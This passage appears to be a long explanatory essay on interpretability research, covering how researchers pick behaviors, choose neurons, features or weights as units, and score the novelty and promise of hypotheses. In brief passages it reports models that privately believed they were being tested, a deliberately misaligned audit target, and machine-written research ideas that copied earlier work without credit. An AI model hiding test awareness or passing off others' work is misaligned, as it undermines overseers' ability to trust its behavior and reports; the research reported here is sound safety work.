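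The argument for complete understanding, by contrast, would change which behaviors are worth studying. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares mechanistic understanding to a software debugger, which reveals mistaken assumptions that a programmer might never think to test from outside. It also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will fail on a future model. On this view, a simple behavior is a good place to start because researchers may be able to explain all of it. The essay reports explanations of behaviors about as complex as IOI, each using only half a dozen neurons and attention channels (the individual numbers inside a head), but the researchers got them by training new, simpler models instead of explaining existing ones.

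A commenter on the essay doubted that anyone could understand a whole network, because AI systems absorb so much of the world's detail. To be sure of the answer to even one question, a person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Parts that compensate for damage, like the backup name movers in IOI, make this hard in practice. The commenter added that if defenders settle for partial but more reliable answers, it is unclear how their program differs from the pragmatic one. Another commenter replied that practical monitoring methods may stop working once developers optimize against them, and that AI labor might make the ambitious approach feasible in time.

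There is still interest in fuller understanding. Cammarata claims in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work. If Cammarata is right, complex behaviors will become more tractable, which will change their ranking but not their importance.

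### What automated discovery contributes

AI systems are more useful for finding candidate behaviors than for ranking them. Google DeepMind had language models read transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning and flag anything odd. Training can reinforce only what a model does, so any behavior it strengthened probably appears somewhere in those transcripts, unless it came from an earlier stage of training. The search revealed evaluation awareness and expressions of frustration. But the team found this work much less productive before it had a goal, even though the language models could flag oddities without one.

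Other tools compare two models. One project that Google DeepMind supervised compared a reasoning model with the base model from which developers had trained it. For each token of the reasoning model's text, a program measured how much the two models' predictions differed, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In one common form it is

D = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token v. The divergence was small almost everywhere and large at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders its approach. The researchers found that the base model could reconsider quite well once someone supplied the "Wait". They guessed that reasoning training had mainly taught the model when to do so. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning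 model only to signal when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The program located the differences, and the researchers saw that one group of them might explain what the training had taught.

Tools can also reveal behaviors that never appear in the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without mentioning it, and the researchers confirmed this with independent methods. Agents using the tool also beat the alternatives on a benchmark that required investigating a deliberately misaligned model.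 The researchers had planted the problem in that model, so they already knew it was worth finding, but no one has established that in advance for an oddity in an ordinary model.

People also influence what such tools find. Anthropic's automated auditing tool Petri starts from a library of scenarios, and version 2.0 added 70 more, according to the company's *Alignment Science Blog*. If none of the scenarios provokes a behavior, it will not appear on the list.

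It would help to know what share of the behaviors these tools surface are worth pursuing. Google DeepMind gives examples of its findings but no such figure. The share is hard to measure because researchers normally follow up only the behaviors that look promising and never learn what the rest would have shown. To estimate it, they would first have to decide what counts as worthwhile, then investigate a random sample of everything a tool flagged, including the behaviors that look dull. If 3 of 20 sampled behaviors proved worthwhile, the estimate would be 15%, with a plausible range from about 5% to 36%.

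## Can a score settle whether to study neurons, features or weights?

After choosing a behavior, researchers must decide which parts of the model their explanation will refer to. Wang and colleagues explained IOI in terms of attention heads, but most of the debate since has been about neurons, the features that SAEs find, and components of the weights. A researcher who studies neurons one at a time may miss a concept that the model spreads over 50 of them. Training an SAE to find the concept adds unnecessary work and a new source of error if the concept isn't spread out this way.

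### The reasons for each unit

The main argument for studying neurons is that the model already contains them. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. A researcher can therefore study what activates a neuron, and what it contributes, without training a second network. Sharkey and colleagues connect early work on single neurons with the neuron doctrine in neuroscience, which treats the individual neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system.

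Researchers then found polysemantic neurons, which respond to things that seem unrelated. A well-known one, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a person rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

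The usual explanation, that models let the directions for different concepts overlap, is called superposition. A space of 768 dimensions has only 768 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it has room for vastly more that are almost at right angles. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.036 (the cosine of the angle between them). Suppose the model wants to read the strength of one concept while k others are active, each with strength 1. The others add noise of roughly

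√(k/768)

With 50 other concepts active, the noise is about 0.26, which is tolerable if the concept itself has strength 1. With 24,576 active, the noise would be 5.7, too much to recover any concept. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at a time. An SAE relies on the same assumption when it represents each activation with a small set of active features.

Weights appeal to researchers who want a description that holds for every input. Activations change with each text, while the weights stay the same. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split all of a network's weights W into components,

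W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

and trained the components so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input and each is as simple as possible. Each component is supposed to be a piece of machinery, such as the part of the weights that recalls one kind of fact, and it can extend across several layers. The training has to balance these aims, and the researchers choose the balance.

Superposition may also affect the weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that features squeezed into the same residual stream end up with useless connections between them. Two features can be strongly connected but never active together. Turner and colleagues call connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior "interference weights". To find them in a one-layer transformer, they scored each connection by how much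 it affected the output and whether it helped. They note that interference can be defined in other ways. Their method also needs a sample of text, so the weights alone do not provide a description that holds for every input.

### Why the SAE objective does not fix the dictionary size

Researchers who choose features must still decide how many to look for. With the dictionary written out, the SAE objective is the average of

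‖h − (z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m)‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m)

where h is an activation, d₁ to d_m are the feature directions (each of length 1), and z₁ to z_m are their strengths, which are never negative. The researchers set both the dictionary size m and the weight λ on sparsity before training begins.

Training dictionaries of several sizes and keeping the one with the lowest value is not a sound way to choose the size. A larger dictionary can do anything a smaller one can by leaving its extra features unused, so the best possible value never gets worse as m grows. In the extreme case, the dictionary is a lookup table with one feature for every activation in the data, pointing in that activation's direction. Such a dictionary explains nothing about the model, but if the SAE could always pick the right feature, no other dictionary would score better, because the strengths of several features must add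 up to at least the length of whatever they reconstruct.

The sparsity term can also favor combinations over their parts. Suppose an activation contains "red" and "triangle", each with strength 1 and at right angles to each other. A dictionary with a separate feature for each has a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single "red triangle" feature reconstructs the same activation just as well, with a penalty of √2λ, or about 1.41λ. If red triangles are common enough in the data, training will favor the combined feature whether or not the model processes a red triangle as one thing.

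The usual proxy scores, such as reconstruction error and the number of active features, don't solve this problem. They help compare two training methods at the same dictionary size and sparsity, but they don't show whether 20 active features with a larger error are better than 60 with a smaller one. SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, can also do well on common summary scores, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the features reflect anything the model learned.

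Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs would eventually converge on the right features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they define canonical units as a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. When they moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, some could replace similar existing features, while others improved reconstruction by adding information the smaller SAE had missed. This suggests using the largest dictionary available, but their other experiment counts against that. When they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, many features broke down into more general ones. For example, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

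Small dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and the features in large ones were often combinations. A feature for Einstein may still be the most useful unit for studying how a model recalls facts about physicists, while one for Germany may suit someone studying geography. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for canonical units with other methods or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

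Other researchers doubt that a direction is the right unit. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering direction that made a model perform four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. He also trained two directions that each steered toward one task but, when added together, steered toward an unrelated third. If each direction stood for one concept, adding it more strongly should produce more of that concept, and adding two directions should produce both concepts. Hewitt optimized his directions for these effects, so the experiments show that such directions exist, but not that the model normally uses them. He responds to the objection that his directions are unnatural by arguing that directions from SAEs are no more natural, and that it is unclear what should count as an atomic feature.

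### The 2026 dispute about neurons

If SAEs do not yield a unique set of features, neurons become more attractive to study, provided that people can understand them. In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that people can. He had helped find the circuit that researchers took as the original example of superposition, in which InceptionV1 seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. He now says that nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from those neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. He also thinks the cat and car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

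His strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were when he used later improvements in architecture and kept the model size and training data the same. Because the number of neurons didn't change, a shortage of them can't explain why the original ones were hard to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars of every kind, instead of arbitrary mixtures. This is good evidence against superposition in that model's neurons, but image models may differ from language models, and a person still had to decide which neurons were easy to interpret.

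For language models, Cammarata offers a rougher estimate. A neuron's activation in a modern model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, often in response to different things, so he treats each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A 2023 OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two projects used different models, tools and measures, so the difference does not show how much easier neurons have become to interpret.

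The 90% also depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata concedes. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Someone who goes by spelling will group "iy" with "diy", because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", while someone who goes by meaning will group "diy" with "do it yourself". Cammarata sees a single job that expanded during training, a process he calls recursive generalization. All three people can agree on which texts activate the neuron and still score it differently.

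Weak activations raise the same problem. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. A rater could reasonably look only at the strongest responses and see the Titanic, or look further down the list and see an assortment of things from the same era.

Different counting rules could change the total without any new measurements. If raters count two related jobs as one, Cammarata's figure rises from 90% to 97%. He says that many of the 90% have small related offshoots. If, hypothetically, half of them did and raters counted each offshoot as a job, the figure would fall to 45%. The figure also depends on whether raters count poles or whole neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those neurons might still do two unrelated things.

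Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important. He had taken the number out of the essay, but early reviewers felt unanchored without one. He warns against optimizing the score, which would be easy. An agent could raise the share of neurons with one job by writing broader descriptions, such as "ships, voyages and technology of the steam age" for the Titanic neuron.

Other researchers had objections that a better threshold would not answer. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, which draws on MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models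 and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said that he was not announcing a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right. Cammarata estimates how many neurons have a function that a person can name, while Hilton's figure refers to how much of the whole computation people understand. Someone can know that one neuron detects the Titanic without knowing how the model combines that neuron with thousands of others to answer a question about shipwrecks. Hilton's percentage also depends on a judgment, because there is no agreed way to count a model's inner workings.

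### Other ways to score a neuron

In November, Goodfire published more detailed results in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers accept that a neuron may seem to have one meaning or several depending on what someone counts as a concept, so they look at what each neuron does in the circuits it belongs to and group its uses into "modes". In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. The researchers also had agents write descriptions of neurons and tested whether the descriptions predicted when the neurons would fire.

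Grouping by function is closer to what researchers want to know than grouping by topic, but someone must still decide how similar two uses must be to count as one mode. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron for Colorado has a rare tornado mode. A person could call the two uses unrelated, or notice that the words have similar endings and that Colorado has tornadoes.

Tigges and colleagues also measured sparsity, which does not require anyone to name a concept. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. If so few neurons matter for each token, a person has much less to explain.

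Even this score can support opposite conclusions. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured what share of its neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, so by that measure larger models are cleaner. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Someone tracing everything the model does with one token would have about twenty times as many neurons to read. The share also depends on which neurons are counted. The model Goodfire tested has an extra expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted it, the share of neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%.

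Another approach is to look at what a neuron contributes instead of what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds both to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of a Gospel. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. Judged by its inputs alone, it is a textbook case of polysemanticity. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Researchers could reasonably give this neuron opposite scores, depending on whether they want to know what it detects or what it contributes. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a neuron with a clear meaning is often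 only a small part of the explanation.

All these percentages also depend on the texts used to measure them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's results would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. A neuron may do one thing in ordinary text and another in the rare situations that safety researchers worry about. Someone would have to choose the mix of texts before a program could compute the score, and that choice depends on which behaviors matter.

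Neurons and features may each be the right unit to study in different parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models need compression much more in the residual stream than in the MLPs. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but must write its results into a stream of 768 numbers. Linsefors also expects that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and she cites a weight-decomposition method that found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If she is right, researchers could study the MLPs neuron by neuron but would still need something like features for the stream between them. She presents this as her current belief about models that are using most of their capacity, so it is a reason to run more tests but does not yet settle which unit to study where.

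### Description length

The scores so far apply to a unit that someone has already picked. Minimum description length, a principle from statistics, allows different units to compete. It favors the explanation that gives the shortest total message, counting both the explanation and whatever the explanation leaves out:

total bits = bits for the explanation + bits for the data, given the explanation

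For an SAE, the explanation is the dictionary, and the data are the activations. A lookup table with a feature for every activation is unattractive because its dictionary is as long as the data. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applied the idea to images of handwritten digits and found that the shortest descriptions used features for line segments. Features for whole memorized digits made the dictionary too long, and features for tiny fragments made the description of each image too long.

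Suppose that two SAEs reconstruct GPT-2 Small's residual stream equally well. The smaller has 24,576 features and uses 40 for each activation, while the larger has 98,304 and uses 35. (The numbers of active features are invented.) Specifying which of m features is active takes log₂ m bits. If each feature's strength and each number in the dictionary takes 8 bits, describing an activation with k active features takes k(log₂ m + 8) bits.

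| | Smaller SAE | Larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the dictionary | 151 million | 604 million |
| Bits for each activation | 903 | 860 |
| Total for 5 million activations | 4.67 billion | 4.91 billion |
| Total for 20 million activations | 18.2 billion | 17.8 billion |

The larger dictionary requires 453 million more bits but saves about 43 bits on each activation, so it gives a shorter total description only after about 10.6 million activations. Unlike the SAE objective, description length can be used to choose between the dictionaries for a fixed set of data. But the choice depends on the amount of data, and nothing about GPT-2 Small determines whether a researcher should describe 5 million activations or 20 million. The researcher also has to decide how much reconstruction error to allow.

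To compare neurons with features, researchers must also decide what the reader already knows. A reader who has the model's weights also has the direction that each neuron writes, so a description in terms of neurons needs no extra dictionary. If the reader doesn't have the weights, the description has to include those directions too, and neurons lose much of this advantage. The result also depends on the code, because a code that gives short names to grammatical concepts will favor units that match them. Researchers can agree on such conventions, but their choice partly determines which units score better.

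### Surprise accounting

Hilton's organization has proposed a related criterion that scores an explanation of a behavior instead of a description of activations. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Hilton adds up two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior, given the explanation

The idea is that a behavior looks like a huge coincidence until someone explains it. Suppose a model chooses the right one of two names in 1,000 sentences. If each choice were a coin flip, this would have a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 1,000 bits of surprise. Now suppose that someone finds a mechanism in the weights that should give the right name with a probability of 0.99 each time. The remaining surprise is

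−1,000 × log₂ 0.99 ≈ 14.5 bits

The explanation also adds surprise of its own, because it relies on facts about the weights that would be unlikely in a random network, such as a head that copies names. If those facts add 120 bits, the total is about 135 bits, and the explanation has accounted for most of the coincidence. An explanation that just listed the model's 1,000 answers would remove all the surprise from the behavior but add 1,000 bits of its own, so it would not reduce the total.

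Surprise accounting does not favor any one unit. An explanation may refer to neurons in one layer, directions in the residual stream and some of the weights elsewhere, as long as the total surprise is low. It is also stricter than counting the neurons whose functions can be named, because the explanation has to show why the parts together produce the behavior.

The score still depends on what people expect of an unexplained model. The 1,000 bits come from assuming it would guess at random. If people instead expected any trained model to get 90% of such sentences right, the same record would start with only about 152 bits of surprise, and the mechanism would save about 17 bits instead of 865. Someone also has to choose the behavior and decide what a random network would look like. The total doesn't depend on who will read the explanation, so a list of obscure facts about individual weights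 can score better than a longer explanation that refers to names and repetition. Researchers who want to understand the model must therefore decide how many extra bits they will accept for an explanation that a person can follow.

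## Can a program tell whether a hypothesis is new?

After researchers choose a behavior and the units to explain it in, they need hypotheses to test. An agent can write hundreds, so it would help if a program could discard the ones someone has already tested.

A hypothesis can be new to the literature, meaning nobody has published it, new to the system that proposes it, or surprising, meaning someone who knew the existing evidence would have expected it to be false. If an agent that had never read about IOI guessed that some heads copy names, the hypothesis would be new to the agent but not to the literature. A claim that one head in an obscure model attends to the previous token may be unpublished but unsurprising.

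### Comparing a hypothesis with earlier work

Most systems check whether a hypothesis is new to the literature by searching for similar work and having a language model compare the results with the hypothesis. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a pipeline for biology that splits the question into parts, such as the intervention, its target and the organism, and combines synonyms for them into many search queries. It also searches by meaning, in case earlier researchers used unusual terms. A model then decides whether anyone has studied that combination of parts. Other systems ask an LLM judge (a language model that grades text) for a novelty score. The judge in *NanoResearch* (2026) gives 1 or 2 out of 10 to a near-duplicate and 9 or 10 to an idea whose core goes beyond routine recombination.

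Finding the earlier work can be harder than recognizing it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When given a disguised proposal and its source, GPT-4o recognized the match 89% of the time, but it succeeded only 68.5% of the time when it had to find the source with an academic search engine. OpenNovelty, a later system that compares individual contributions, does better. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, planted copies of papers among earlier work, and OpenNovelty identified all the exact copies and at least 96% of the paraphrases. When they scattered a paper's claims across several others, it detected 76–78% of cases. Their collections held only one or two thousand papers each, so searching the whole literature would be harder.

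A judge may give an unstable verdict even when it has the right papers. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) paired each of a set of conference submissions that reviewers had praised for originality with a less original idea. Some of the weaker ideas came from rejected papers, and others from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only the research area. Six models had to pick the more novel idea in each pair. One prompt included the information that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and another prompt left this out. On the pairs with machine-generated ideas, GPT-5.4's accuracy differed by 52.6 percentage points between the two prompts, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. The researchers had assumed that the generated ideas were less novel, and an expert who checked 30 pairs agreed on all of them. The instability doesn't depend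 on that assumption, because opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

Giving the judges related papers raised their accuracy by at most 16 points and sometimes misled them. One judge had correctly called an idea novel, but after seeing separate papers on its two ingredients, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of the two.

Agreement with human ratings can hide such failures. Liu and Zhai tested RAG-Novelty, a judge that rates a paper after receiving a summary of related work. On papers with extreme scores, its ratings correlated at 0.69 with reviewers' scores for technical novelty. The correlation barely changed when they swapped the summary for that of a random other paper, so the judge was hardly using the related work. It was probably responding to general quality, because the reviewers' novelty scores almost always matched the decision to accept or reject the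 paper. The correlation disappeared among accepted papers alone.

A cheaper method needs no judge. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If e(x) is the embedding of a hypothesis x, and P is a collection of earlier papers, a simple novelty score is the distance to the nearest paper:

novelty(x) = min over p in P of ‖e(x) − e(p)‖

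In Liu and Zhai's tests, a score of this kind fell almost every time they added a copy or a paraphrase of a paper to the collection. But in 197 real cases where a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work, adding that work lowered the score only 25% of the time. The score is the minimum distance to any paper in the collection, so it falls only if the added paper becomes the nearest one, and the named work typically ranked eighth among the paper's neighbors. If the nearest paper is at a distance of 0.20 and the work the reviewer named is at 0.27, the score stays at 0.20.

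### The system's own record

A program can more easily check whether a hypothesis is new to the system, because the system can keep a complete list of its earlier hypotheses. HYVE, the agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), hypothesizes what a circuit component does and tests the hypothesis. If the test refutes it, HYVE takes the failed hypothesis into account when writing the next one.

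Different sentences can state the same hypothesis, so the list still needs some interpretation. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explores datasets without a human-supplied research question. The system groups hypotheses with similar embeddings, asks GPT-4o several times whether two of them are equivalent, and merges them if more than 70% of the answers are yes. Human annotators judged about 91% of the merged pairs they checked to be real duplicates, but they did not check for duplicates that the system had failed to merge.

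The list also leaves out the underlying language model's training data. A model that appears to propose the name movers in IOI may be recalling them from that data.

### Bayesian surprise

AutoDiscovery uses surprise to decide where to search next. Before an experiment, it asks a language model n times whether the hypothesis is true. Afterwards it shows the model the results and asks n times again. Let k be the number of "true" answers before the experiment and k′ the number after it. The system turns these counts into two beliefs about θ, the probability that the data support the hypothesis. Each belief is a Beta distribution, a standard curve for describing uncertainty about a probability:

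before: Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

after: Beta(1 + k + k′, 1 + 2n − k − k′)

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

surprise = ∫ p_after(θ) ln [p_after(θ) / p_before(θ)] dθ

In an example with invented counts, a model judges the hypothesis that the "cryptographic keys" feature makes GPT-2 Small fail on sentences about keys, and calls it true in 8 of 10 answers. After the model is shown that removing the feature did not restore accuracy, it calls the hypothesis true in only 1 of 10. The belief moves from Beta(9, 3) to Beta(10, 12), its average falls from 0.75 to 0.45, and the surprise is about 2.4. AutoDiscovery counts this as a discovery because the average has crossed 0.5. If all ten answers after the results had been "true", the average would have risen to 0.86, and the system would have counted no surprise.

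Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues asked people with advanced degrees in science or engineering to rate hypotheses that the system had found surprising. The raters were surprised by 67% of the hypotheses it found by pursuing Bayesian surprise, but by only 11% when it pursued hypotheses that a model had directly rated as surprising. A measured change of belief was therefore a much better guide to what people found surprising than the model's direct rating. The datasets came from fields such as biology and economics, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to interpretability.

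The original method always compared results with what the model believed before the search began, so a system could count nearly the same discovery many times. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) let the model read the 25 most similar earlier findings before it stated its belief. They measured belief from 0 to 1 and counted a change of at least 0.3 as a surprise. For example, a drop from 0.8 to 0.3 counts, but if the earlier findings had already lowered the belief to 0.4, the experiment changes it by only 0.1 and doesn't count. About 37% of the surprises disappeared under this stricter method.

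Bayesian surprise also can't be used to screen untested proposals, because someone has to run the experiment first (although a system can learn where surprises tend to occur). The score depends on one model's prior beliefs, so well-known facts will score as surprising if the model is poorly informed. A bug in the experiment can also change those beliefs as much as a discovery can.

### Originality and reuse in machine-generated ideas

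In a 2024 study with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, experts rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from other experts. Gupta and Pruthi then asked whether experts would reach the same conclusion if they actively looked for copying. They gave 13 experts 50 machine-written proposals and papers, including four examples that the 2024 study had published. The experts found that 18 of the 50 documents copied or borrowed heavily from earlier work without credit. The researchers who wrote the earlier work confirmed 12 of these cases, or 24% of the 50 documents, but Gupta and Pruthi could not reach some of the researchers for the other cases. Two of the four published examples were among the confirmed cases. One described a known method but called its "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph".

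The experts knew they were supposed to find copying, which may have made them too ready to see it. The study also had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it can't show that machines reuse more than people do. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now old. But the study shows that a reader can sincerely rate an idea as novel because they don't know the source.

More recent work suggests that LLM judges and experts also differ in what they find original. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) gave models the earlier work behind a published paper and asked for five research questions. For 50 papers, two experts compared GPT-5.5's best question with the published paper's question, without knowing which was which. One expert found the published question less obvious in 78% of cases, and the other in 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro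 preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 52%. The experts considered many of the generated questions narrow and too close to the background papers. Embeddings, however, placed the published questions closer to those papers on average.

The comparison somewhat favors the authors, because a language model reconstructed their questions from the finished papers and the wording could reflect what the research later achieved. The two experts agreed with each other only 60% of the time.

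Ideas that look original one at a time can be repetitive as a group. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared the ideas in 11,683 published papers with ideas that nine models generated from related earlier work. Connecting separate lines of research was the main motivation for 12.1% of the human ideas and 47–64% of the models' ideas. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, which told the models to look for gaps across the papers. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), agents reached only 18% of the human level at matching ideas that researchers had pursued. Models that might have seen the relevant papers in training did no better. A low score could mean either that the agents were original or that they were unproductive.

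### How cheap novelty is in interpretability

A specific claim about a model's parts is almost always unpublished. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so for 50 behaviors there are 7,200 claims of the form "this head contributes to this behavior". An agent could quickly write all of them, and a literature search would find almost none. Many unpublished claims are also trivial, such as the claim that a head's output changes when its input does.

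Whether a search finds earlier work depends on how general the claim is. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that proposes and tests interpretability hypotheses. It reported that one attention head in Pythia-1B, a small language model, helps the model state what another person believes. Ablating that head cut accuracy on such questions from 0.86 to 0.34. Probably nobody had already published this claim about this head. The broader claim, that models use separate heads for facts and for other people's beliefs, is harder to check, because someone must judge whether earlier researchers described the same division in other words.

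Novelty is hard to check in interpretability because old ideas often return under new names. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs to decades of research on sparse coding and dictionary learning, and note that the search for circuits resembles 1990s work that extracted simple state machines from recurrent networks. A search for "circuit" could easily miss those papers. The Mechanist team tried to reduce the problem by organizing about 13,000 interpretability papers and posts in a database that merges synonymous terms. For each query, their agent also writes an imaginary abstract in the vocabulary of the relevant field and looks for real papers that resemble it.

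To evaluate the agent's hypotheses, the team had three systems propose ten each in four areas, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored them for novelty, impact and testability. Mechanist scored highest. Human experts helped grade the systems' experiments, but the novelty scores came from the model alone, so they have the weaknesses that Sternlicht and colleagues found in other judges. The team also measured the variety of larger sets of hypotheses by their average distance from the center of the set:

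D = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − c‖

where hᵢ is the embedding of hypothesis i and c is the average of all n embeddings. The database increased this variety. But a set of unrelated nonsense would also score well, and the formula never compares the hypotheses with published work.

Of the three meanings, newness to the system comes closest to being verifiable, because the program can search the whole record. A literature search can prove that a hypothesis is old by finding it, but if the search finds nothing, it may have missed an earlier statement of the hypothesis. A program can compute surprise once someone has chosen a model and a threshold, and the result describes that model's beliefs.

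None of these scores shows that a hypothesis is valuable. Human raters found AutoDiscovery's hypotheses about equally interesting and useful whichever of four scores guided the search, even though Bayesian surprise led to far more hypotheses that surprised them. An old hypothesis can also be worth testing. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports that an agent recovered neurons that people had already found by hand. This is useful evidence about the agent because the neurons were already known.

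## Can a program tell which hypotheses are worth testing?

Even if a program could remove every hypothesis that someone has already tested, an agent might be left with hundreds and only enough time or money to test a few. It would need to pick the promising ones, meaning those where a test would teach researchers a lot for the time and money it takes. Nobody knows how much a test will teach them until they have run it, so the agent could only predict which hypotheses are promising.

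Suppose a hypothesis is true with probability p, that it would be worth V₁ to the researchers to confirm it and V₀ to refute it, and that the test costs C. Then

promise = [p × V₁ + (1 − p) × V₀] / C

GPT-2 Small's trouble with "the keys" is an example. The single-feature explanation failed, but a researcher could still test whether a group of features causes the errors together. "Gave the keys to" may also lead the model to predict a phrase like "the keys to the car", so it writes "the" where the scoring rule requires a name. The numbers below are invented.

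| | Group of features | Common phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being true | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Value if true | 10 | 3 |
| Value if false | 1 | 1 |
| Cost in hours | 8 | 0.5 |
| Promise per hour | 0.35 | 4.4 |

The phrase looks like the more promising explanation. But a team that cares only about internal mechanisms might value that explanation at 0.2 if true and 0 if false. Its promise would then fall to 0.24, and the order would reverse.

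A program can estimate an experiment's cost from similar experiments. It can also check a forecaster's probabilities afterwards, by seeing whether hypotheses given a 60% chance turn out to be true about 60% of the time. It can't check the value of a result this way, because that depends on what the researchers want and what the result leads to later.

Past research doesn't fill this gap, because researchers never test most proposed hypotheses. They follow up only the ones that look promising, as they do with the oddities that automated tools flag. Even if every hypothesis a team tests succeeds, the team can't tell whether it chose well or whether nearly any choice would have worked.

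Researchers call skill at such forecasts "research taste", though the term often covers more. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results.

### Expert preferences as the answer key

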